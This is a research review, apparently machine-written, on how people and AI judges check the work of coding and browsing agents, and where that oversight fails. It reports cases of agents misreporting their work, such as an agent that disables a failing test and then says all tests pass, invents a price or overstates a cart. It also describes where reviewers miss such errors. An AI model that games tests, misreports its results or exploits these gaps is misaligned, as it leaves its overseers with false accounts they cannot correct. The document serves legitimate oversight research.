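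Pull request size also complicates comparisons between file positions. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a file in position 30, so comparing position 1 with position 30 partly means comparing pull requests of different sizes. The share of files with hidden bugs was above 60% in pull requests with two or three files, 35% in those with ten, and above 59% in those with more than 20.

The definition of a hidden bug is also loose, covering 57% of the files in the analysis. Rahman and colleagues identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "crash" in developers' descriptions of their changes, and a fix may address a bug that existed long before the review.

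### Comments are a poor measure of detection

Rahman and colleagues also found that each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds that any given file gets a comment by about 8.7%. With ten additional files, the odds fall by about 60%. Part of this decline is arithmetic, since a reviewer who leaves three comments on every pull request, whatever its size, will comment on a smaller share of the files in a large one.

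Files that received comments were, if anything, slightly more likely to need a bug fix later. The odds of having received a comment were 12% higher for files with a hidden bug than for files without one, or 17% higher after adjusting for the size of the pull request. The researchers call this an "attention-effectiveness gap".

Reviewers probably comment more on files that are complicated or badly written, and such files are also likely to contain further bugs, so the gap doesn't mean that comments are useless. To find out how many bugs the comments prevented, researchers would need to know how many the same files would have had without them.

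The result is a better argument against using comments to measure detection, since a reviewer can comment on a file and still miss the bug in it. The same objection applies to the 219,476 pull requests Fregnan and colleagues collected, which show that reviewers are less active further down the list of files. Only the experiment with 106 developers measured whether reviewers found the errors.

### From a list of files to a transcript

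An evaluator who reads a transcript from top to bottom may well spend less time on its later segments, as reviewers do with later files. In the shop owner's example, those segments include the failed test and the edit that disabled it. If the evaluator starts with the final report instead, they might pay the least attention somewhere in the middle, but a study of file lists can't show whether this happens.

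The difference between the two planted errors, if it is real, would matter more for transcripts than for code. Many of an agent's errors resemble the corner case because no single segment looks wrong. The shop owner's agent writes that all tests pass, and an evaluator can see that this is misleading only by comparing it with an edit hundreds of lines earlier. People may rarely make such comparisons unprompted. The developers in Abid and colleagues' study could open any file in the program but spent 94% of their time inside the method they had to summarise, and when they looked elsewhere, they mostly looked at the lines just before or after it. The "1 skipped" at the end of the test output is more like the missing break, because an evaluator who knows to look for it can catch it without following the rest of the run.

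Researchers can reorder the alphabetical list of files in a code change without altering the change, but an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. If evaluators missed more errors late in a run, they might be tired or might have lost track of what the agent was doing. To separate these explanations, researchers could plant the same self-contained error early in some runs and late in others.

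Readers may also have less reason to jump around in a transcript than in code. Peitek, Siegmund and Apel report in *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?* that earlier studies found novices tend to read code like prose, while experts tend to follow the order in which the program runs. A transcript already lists the agent's steps in the order they happened, so both habits would lead readers from top to bottom.

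Skipping part of a transcript is often more reasonable than skipping part of a pull request. Everything in a pull request becomes part of the software if the reviewer accepts it, but a transcript also contains searches that led nowhere, files the agent opened but didn't use, and edits it later undid. An evaluator who skips these may miss nothing that affects the result.

We can't infer the size of the position effect in a long agent run from its size in the experiment. Fregnan and colleagues expected a stronger effect in larger changes, but used five files because they feared that people would abandon a longer review. The files totaled fewer than 300 lines, less than the output of the first test run in the shop owner's example.

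## Do reviewers look harder at code written by AI agents?

Reviewers look longer at code when they think an AI wrote it, but the available studies don't show that they find more of its errors. On GitHub, where agents now submit large numbers of pull requests, people who review many of them approve a growing share and write fewer comments. Either better code or careless reviewing could explain that trend.

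### What an AI label does to a reviewer's gaze

Khojah and colleagues isolated the effect of an AI label by attaching it to code that people had written. They took code from versions of two open-source Python projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and labeled some segments as the output of a fictional tool, "CodeForgeAI". Each of the 32 participants, all software practitioners, reviewed two files with labels and two without. The same segments were labeled for some participants and unlabeled for others, so differences in the code could not explain differences in gaze.

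People fixated longer on labelled code, especially when it was complex. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line segment and about five seconds, or a third, on six lines with nested conditions. It made almost no difference on the shortest segments. Saccades were about equally long with and without the label. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of close reading, so they conclude that reviewers gave labelled code more time but not more scrutiny. This test may be too strict, because rereading lines at the usual pace is also a more thorough check, and saccade length wouldn't show it.

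The extra time may not be purely a response to AI authorship either. The label highlighted the code on screen and displayed the prompt, or instruction, that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt. Seven treated it as documentation and read it first to learn what the code was for. Five treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth to check that the code matched it, and two did both. An evaluator with a full transcript can also check the agent's work against the instruction, since the transcript includes it. The shop owner from the earlier example, who asked the agent to make sure the tests pass, might notice that a skipped test doesn't satisfy that instruction.

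Reviewers' opinions of AI also influenced what they checked. Twelve participants said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect its logic to be sound and focused on readability and style, while those who trusted it less focused on logic. The study did not measure how many faults reviewers caught, so it does not show which group caught more or whether the extra 15 seconds helped.

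An AI label can also draw attention away from the code. Khojah and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written a small fix. Tests can reveal errors that are hard to see by reading, so this is often a sensible way to save effort. Relying on the tests would fail in the shop owner's case, because the agent disabled the one that exposed its mistake.

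An experiment on urgency gives some idea of how much extra attention helps, because it scored the reviews for correctness. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six fixes to a Java charting program, each labelled as high or low priority and as the work of a senior or a junior developer. The students spent an average of 449 seconds on high-priority fixes and 406 on low-priority ones, and they looked more at the relevant tests when the priority was high. They judged 70% of the high-priority fixes correctly and 63% of the low-priority ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. With roughly 111 reviews in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 points worse to 19 points better on high-priority fixes, so the extra time may still have helped.

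The author's supposed seniority changed where the students looked but had no detectable effect on their speed or accuracy. These results warrant some caution because the paper's account of its method is muddled in places. One passage describes bug-fixing with an AI assistant, which seems to belong to a different experiment.

### Does scrutiny fade with experience?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub. Their 11,429 reviews span about seven months of 2025 and mostly concern four agents: Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. The researchers divided the reviews into deciles by how many agent pull requests the reviewer had already handled. From the first decile to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular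 lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

The change within individual reviewers is smaller. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and did not change for the rest. The first and last deciles differ more partly because they are the extremes. The paper doesn't make clear whether it defines the deciles relative to each person's own total. If it doesn't, the last decile contains only the busiest reviewers, who may have been more lenient from the start.

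Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that agents' code deserves more trust. They may have too much to review and approve pull requests to clear the backlog. Or many uneventful reviews may have habituated them to approving by reflex.

The researchers favour habituation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers with well-calibrated trust would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. However, if agents' code improved, an equally careful reviewer would find less to object to and write fewer comments.

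The fall in comments may not be separate evidence from the rise in approvals. As approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, the share of reviews that did not approve fell from 72.1% to 57.6%, a relative drop of 20%. If approving reviews contain almost no inline comments and the others contain as many as before, comments should also fall by about 20%, which is close to the 22% that Yu and colleagues observed.

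Some of the data are consistent with a growing backlog. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That includes the wait before the reviewer looked at the pull request, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

Yu and colleagues also tried to rule out a change in the reviewers' task. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general, since approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. But we would expect the same results if only the agents had improved, and the paper acknowledges that all four agents received updates during 2025. A statistical model that included both experience and calendar date linked approval to experience. Experience and date are hard to separate, because a person's tenth review always comes after their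 first, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews. People may also learn which tasks an agent does well, and so get better code from the same agent.

Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, which they would have needed to choose between the explanations. If the share of pull requests with faults fell as approvals rose, the reviewers' growing trust would be justified. If that share stayed the same, reviewers would be letting more faults through, and comparing busy weeks with quiet ones could show whether workload was the cause.

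People now review a larger share of ag's pull requests, however. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues examined 2,860 public repositories for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) and found that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human pull requests (about 14%). They present this as contrary to the habituation finding, but both can be true, since a project can review more of its agents' work while each reviewer becomes more lenient. The periods studied also barely overlap, because the data in *Habituation at the Gate* end in July 2025.

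### Who reviews agents' pull requests, and what they write

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that AI authorship alone was not a reason to reject a pull request. Respondents said that the effort they put into a review depended on whether the pull request had a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would take responsibility for it. People's accounts of their reviewing can differ from what they do. Khojah's participants, for example, said they reviewed thoroughly, but their saccades did not show it.

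Two studies of public records provide a partial check. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 agent pull requests with 5,574 human ones from the same repositories. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations about specific blocks of code.

| Measure | Agent-written code | Human-written code | Source |
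|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with no review comments | 50.2% | 37.9% | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Pull requests where the author was the only human reviewer | 40.1% | 21.5% | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Pull requests with visible human participation in review | 30.1% | 30.8% | Duma and colleagues |
| Human comments that give instructions to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% | Duma and colleagues |
| Comments per conversation that a human reviewer started | 1.97 | 1.76 | Zhong and colleagues |

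For agent-written code, the "author" in the second row is the person who set the agent to work. If the agent is a tool, this person is reviewing their own work. If the agent is the real author, the person is an independent reviewer, which would make independent review more common for agents' code than for people's. The shop owner is an independent reviewer in this sense, checking work that they requested but somebody else did.

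Comparing agents and humans across different projects can make agent code seem more neglected than it is. Duma and colleagues collected 33,596 agent pull requests from popular repositories, and 61% had no recorded review. In repositories that also had human pull requests, 29% of the agent pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human ones, and people took part in both kinds about equally often. Some maintainers also read a change and merge it without commenting, which these data don't record.

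Agents' changes to tests may get the least attention. In projects that merge some work without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' test pull requests had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. They suggest that projects decide what to review by perceived risk, but a change to a test can also be risky, as the shop owner's case shows.

AI agents also write many of the reviews. In the repositories that Duma and colleagues used for their comparison, AI agents did all the reviewing for 58% of the reviewed agent pull requests and 53% of the reviewed human ones. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code.

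People's comments on agents' pull requests are often instructions, such as telling the agent to fix a formatting error, and these don't show how much of the change the reviewer read. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests and found neither an exchange of feedback nor code changes by the reviewer in 79% of them. One or the other appeared in 29 of 49 Copilot pull requests, but in only 1 of 167 from Codex. Some developers may correct the agent privately before it opens the pull request, in which case the public record understates their involvement.

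Zhong and colleagues found that conversations about agent-written code last 11.8% more rounds than those about human-written code, but this may not reflect greater scrutiny, because a round is a single comment and the count includes the agent's own replies. About two-thirds of the conversations that people started about agents' code continued past the first comment, compared with 49% of those about human code. In one 16-comment exchange, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then explained that it couldn't. The reviewer had to write more because of the agent's limitations, and may not have inspected the code any more closely.

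Reviewers also asked for clarification less often when an agent had written the code than when a person had (17% of comments, against 31%). They more often made a suggestion without asking a question or pointing out a weakness (33%, against 12%). They may expect less from an agent's explanation than from a colleague's, or they may care less about understanding code that they can tell the agent to change.

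Some reviewers look beyond the change. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agent pull requests named existing code elsewhere in the project. One reviewer, for example, told the agent to use a function the project already had. A reviewer has to know the surrounding code to write such a comment, but may have known it before the review.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

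As agents improve, they make fewer errors, and experiments on visual search suggest that people then miss a larger share of the errors that remain. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described this low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a target more often when few of the images they search contain one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) that making targets rarer can raise miss rates from 10% to 30 or 40%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

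People can miss more targets without becoming worse at telling targets from other things. In signal detection theory, a person makes each decision by comparing the strength of the evidence with a threshold. Suppose the evidence averages 0 when there is no target and 2 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the two averages is the searcher's sensitivity, d′. A searcher who reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds 1 misses 16% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of images without one. With a threshold of 1.5, the same searcher misses 31% of targets and raises false alarms on 7% of images without one.

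Raising the threshold can be rational. If p is the share of images that contain a target, the threshold that gives the fewest errors overall is

d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′.

In this example, the cutoff that minimizes total errors is 1 when half the images contain a target and about 2.1 when a tenth do. At the lower rate, raising the cutoff from 1 to 2.1 cuts total errors from 16% to 7%, but the searcher then misses 54% of the targets. That is an improvement only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, and in agent runs a miss is worse, as Quinn and colleagues argue.

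Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards higher thresholds when targets were rare, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller than their estimate, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign that weaker results went unpublished. In at least one study, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, people did not miss rare lesions more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

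A higher threshold may not be the whole explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. Another account adds a second threshold, which determines how long people search before they decide that nothing is there. Stopping early could matter more in a transcript than in a single image, because the evaluator may never reach the segment with the error.

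People can also miss one rare kind of target while finding plenty of others. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Code reviewers who have hardly ever seen an agent disable a test might also overlook a disabled test, even if they find many small faults in agents' work.

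These experiments use images, and the effect may be weaker in code review. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and reviewers rarely get such immediate feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start to include borderline examples as clear ones become rare. A reviewer who did this would object to smaller and smaller faults as agents improved.

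If the effect carries over, better agents would still reduce the number of bad runs that evaluators accept, but by less than the fall in errors suggests. Suppose the share of runs with an error drops from 50% to 10%, while the chance that an evaluator misses the error rises from 10% to 35%. The share of all runs that are faulty and accepted then falls only from 5% to 3.5%. The reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* could therefore be right that agents' code has improved and still be missing a larger share of the remaining errors.

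## What do people check when they verify a finished agent run?

People who verify a finished agent run mostly check the final result, and many open the record of the run only if the result looks wrong. The most direct evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), which reports three studies at Microsoft Research with 12 participants each. The participants, who all worked at a large technology company, checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its display shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer, so participants could read most of the transcript.

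### The price that the agent made up

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save over four visits in a year by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

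They had little reason to suspect the final answer. The saving is four times the cost of a day's tickets minus the cost of the passes, so overestimating one child's ticket by $5 makes the saving $20 too high, but it still looks plausible.

The agent also had to decide whether the family lived in Washington State, because residents pay less. Only two participants noticed that it had assumed the family lived elsewhere. The agent had asked one of them about residency, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not count such default choices as errors unless the participant had asked for something else, so the count of ten wrong answers is lenient.

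Four participants focused on the final result, and another four looked further only when something in the output seemed unlikely or wrong. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Of the four stages between an error and a verdict, this participant looked and recognised a problem but didn't act on it.

Reading the record does not always help, because parts of it are the agent's own account of what it did. One participant ordering a pizza with side dishes read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. A screenshot would have revealed the mistake where a closer reading of the log would not.

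These results don't give a clean detection rate. The researchers did not plant the errors, participants could change the task as they went along, and some answers were wrong because the agent failed to fix a problem the participant had pointed out.

### How a sensible process hides a wrong answer

For the second study, the researchers gave participants finished runs and asked whether each answer was correct. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. Beside each answer was one of three summaries, with the full record still available:

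- Flowchart, a diagram of the agent's main actions in order
- Citation, a short text justifying the answer, with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots
- Specification, a checklist of requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
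| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The ranking may have little to do with the summaries. Each design came with its own three questions, two of them with wrong answers, and the errors may have been easier to find in the Specification questions. Participants could also say they had insufficient information, which the researchers accepted as correct for both wrong answers shown with Citation but for only one of the two shown with each other design. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9 correct verdicts out of 23 for Flowchart, 12 for Citation and 15 for Specification. Even if every verdict were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between Flowchart and Specification would run from about −2 to 54 percentage points. People using Specification also took longer and turned to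 the full record more often (eight times, against four for Flowchart and two for Citation), and this extra work may have helped them.

Six of the 12 participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

A summary of the process can reveal that the agent left out a step. For one question, the agent had to find highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant caught an error because the diagram of the agent's steps didn't include checking whether a reviewer had a child. But if the agent had included that step and misread the reviews, the diagram would have looked correct.

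How much a reasonable process should reassure an evaluator depends on how often wrong runs also have one. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the answer is right = prior odds × P(reasonable process | right) / P(reasonable process | wrong).

Checking whether an agent's process looks reasonable is nearly useless when the agent plans well but makes mistakes while carrying out the plan, because the process can look reasonable even when the answer is wrong. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the right runs and 90% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then raises the probability that the answer is right from 50% to only 51%. If the process looked reasonable in just half of the wrong runs, the probability would rise to 66%.

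Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 professional developers, 12 of them from one company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Several treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it then did, so they reviewed the plan and skipped much of the code. Some relied on passing tests and some on a quick look at the agent's output and explanations. They rarely watched agents at work, perhaps because they mostly gave them small tasks. There were exceptions, including a developer who said he read and approved every line. Interviews can't show how many errors each habit lets through.

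Explanations may have a similar effect to summaries of the process. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of helping people check data that an AI had extracted from documents. People given an AI-written explanation checked quickly but were less likely to detect errors.

### Faster checks, as many missed errors

Because specification had done best, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built it into the full record for their final study. The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking a requirement or an assumption showed the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a near copy of the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

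The researchers report the effects as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = (1 − 3/(4·df − 1)) × (new average − old average)/s.

Here s is the standard deviation within the groups, and the first factor corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate effects. For two separate groups, df is the total number of observations minus two. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary display. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is −0.67 standard deviations, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

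| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct verdicts, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

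The small gain in accuracy, two more correct verdicts out of 48, came from rejecting fewer right answers. The published averages imply that participants rejected two right answers with the ordinary display and none with the new interface, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each.

The speed gain could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. The interval for the confidence effect only just excludes zero, and it treats verdicts from the same person as independent. If that effect is real, though, the new interface removed a useful warning sign. With the ordinary display, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a second reviewer could have started with the least confident verdicts. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases.

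Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks may have contributed to people missing errors. The researchers had marked the requirements by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a tick. Ticks based on an independent check might have helped people catch more errors, but the study didn't test this.

Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to judge as right or wrong. Nine of the 12 checked things like the arithmetic, and some of them missed an error elsewhere. In the aquarium task, the arithmetic could be correct even if the agent had guessed the youth price.

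These runs resemble the transcripts that evaluators face more than chatbot answers or code changes do, but the tasks were short. Participants in the comparison of summaries estimated that they would need seven or eight minutes to do a typical task themselves, on a scale that stopped at "10+". Checking took them about as long, although that time includes thinking aloud and writing down their reasons. In the final study, many redid the task in the browser. An evaluator can't redo a task that takes a day of skilled work, so people may well miss a larger share of the errors in long runs.

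### Many checks could not have found the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants use a coding agent to write short Python functions. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect in the agent's code that the supplied tests did not catch, and they recorded what participants did to find it. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

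In one of these tasks, which resembles the shop owner's problem with refunds, the function had to total a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They rarely accepted the code without looking further, since in 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests. But in only 35 cases did a targeted check produce evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. (They fixed the other two defects by less targeted means.) As a chain of stages, this is

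49% × 86% × 87% = 37%.

Of the 43 failures, 34 came at the first stage, where participants never had revealing evidence in front of them. In the chest x-ray research, by contrast, clinicians had looked at most of the nodules they missed. The tasks differ because a nodule is already in the image, whereas these participants often had to think of a test before there was anything to see, as does someone verifying an agent's code.

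Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures. Time was a better clue to success. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though fixing a defect itself takes time. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded, possibly because they were reading or thinking. General gaze measures, such as fixations per minute, did not reliably separate success from failure.

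An obvious failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with visibly failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence. Success rates also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

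### What people do when an agent asks permission

Many agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. The request shows the evaluator one segment of the transcript, so they don't have to search for it, but people still approve most requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they consider some decisions more closely than others.

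The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and included one request to run a clearly dangerous command in each session. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may be because people who click through quickly see more requests, so they make up more of the later group. The testers also had none of their own files at risk. Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing the requests with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

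People did better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven. Those who had first written their own rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions that their rules referred to them for a decision.

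Yan's participants rejected more than Anthropic's testers did, possibly because the requests they saw described each action in plain language and because out-of-bounds actions were not rare, at more than a third of the total. Not every approval was a mistake. When asked about every action, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome.

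Requests that show only a command are harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, so a user can read the whole request and still not recognise the danger.

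Practitioners describe themselves as fairly careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 of them, and 73.9% said they manually review an agent's changes, while 67% said they check its reasoning, logs or trajectory. But only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. These answers don't show how much of a log people read when they say they check it.

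### Do people open the cited sources?

People seldom open the sources cited in an agent's answer or research report, even when their task is to judge its accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The highest click rate on references for any system was about 12%. Students more often hovered over a reference to see a preview, but the highest rate for that was only about 22%.

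In everyday use, people click even less. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of their visits to results pages with an AI-written summary. Many probably wanted a quick answer and didn't intend to verify it. Writing an essay gives people more reason to look at sources. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote with a chatbot's help and saw about 26 citations each. When they had to click on a citation to see its details, they clicked about four times on average.

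The agent may not have opened the source either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) compares the links that research agents cite with the pages they open. Claude Sonnet 5 opened between 1.1% and 3.5% of the links it cited, depending on the set of questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 between 0.2% and 2.3%. Two systems that used OpenAI's search tool opened between 9% and 30%. The agents mostly cited from search results, which can contain enough text to support a simple claim. But a reader who assumes the agent read its sources will often be wrong. The reader can check this in the transcript, which records the pages the agent opened.

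A long list of sources can therefore reassure people who haven't read them. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that a large share of the statements from AI search and research tools had no support in the tools' own sources, and that tools that listed many links often left many of them uncited in the text. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of the 63 participants rated their trust in an AI literature review tool's unchecked summaries and reports as high after a short session with it.

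### What the agent assumed, and where it did not look

Some errors, such as wrong assumptions, are hard to find even after opening every source and reading every step, because no part of the transcript looks wrong. When Magentic-UI priced tickets for the Seattle Children's Museum, whose website lists all prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. For the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed that they didn't, and leaving the box unticked added no action to the transcript. Participants in the Microsoft studies liked seeing assumptions listed, and two used the list to find errors, but the researchers had written those lists by hand.

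Searches that find nothing are also hard to check. In three of the wrong answers in the later Microsoft studies, the agent said there was no paintball venue near a go-kart track in Cologne, no gym with early classes near Tompkins Square Park in New York, and no Isabelle Adjani film that fitted the user's criteria, but all three existed. An evaluator could confirm that none of the pages the agent opened contained a match and still accept a false answer. To catch the error, they would have to search beyond those pages.

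The same applies when an agent finds an answer but misses a better source. Every participant in the final study thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete. In the recipe task of the first study, the agent often failed to scroll down to a section of appetisers, even though its heading was already on the screen.

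The shop owner's transcript also has this kind of gap. The agent searched for "refund" and found three files, but opened only one. An owner who read the whole transcript would not know whether the other two files also count refunds as revenue.

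## What do AI judges miss in long transcripts?

AI judges can miss errors even when they have the whole transcript. In the most tightly controlled test, a judge caught every mistaken step but accepted most of the false promises in the final replies. In several other studies, judges located errors less accurately in longer runs.

Developers use AI judges mainly because human review is slow and expensive, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) explains. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues report that contractors took about 15 minutes per recording just to check that it failed to satisfy a given instruction. The best AI judge in that study cost about 40 cents per run. But a judge that misgrades even 10 to 15% of runs can substantially change which agents rank highest, according to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026).

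Some judges never receive the part of the transcript that contains the error. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier judges of web-browsing agents. WebVoyager's judge gets the final answer and the screenshots (only the last 30 if there are too many), but not the full list of actions. WebJudge gets the actions and the screenshots it has scored as most relevant, but not the final answer.

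An AI judge given the full transcript processes every word, including any error, but its verdict might have been the same without the error. Comparing verdicts with and without a planted error, as radiology researchers do, would show whether the error made a difference.

### One fault at a time

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used 400 simulated runs of a customer-support agent. A script handled each refund request correctly in six steps: it verified the customer, looked up the order, read the refund policy, checked eligibility, issued a refund or escalated the case, and replied. Mohammadi kept 100 runs clean and created each of the 300 faulty runs by making one change to a correct run, called its "clean parent".

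Two of the judges used the same language model, Qwen2.5 14B, which is small enough to run on a workstation. One saw only the request and the final reply and judged whether the reply resolved the request. The other saw the full run and had instructions to check each step.

The usual score for such a test is recall, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags. But a judge may flag a faulty run for reasons unrelated to the fault, so Mohammadi also used paired discrimination:

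paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged.

In 50 of the runs, for example, the agent looked up the order a second time when it should have read the refund policy. The reply-only judge flagged 17 of them, a recall of 34%. It also flagged 17 of the 50 clean parents, so its paired discrimination is 17/50 − 17/50 = 0. In another 50 runs, the agent added an invented promise to its reply, such as a courier collection that nobody had arranged. The judge flagged 25 of these and 17 of their parents, which gives a paired discrimination of 25/50 − 17/50 = 0.16.

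| Fault | Reply only: recall | Reply only: paired discrimination | Every step checked: recall | Every step checked: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
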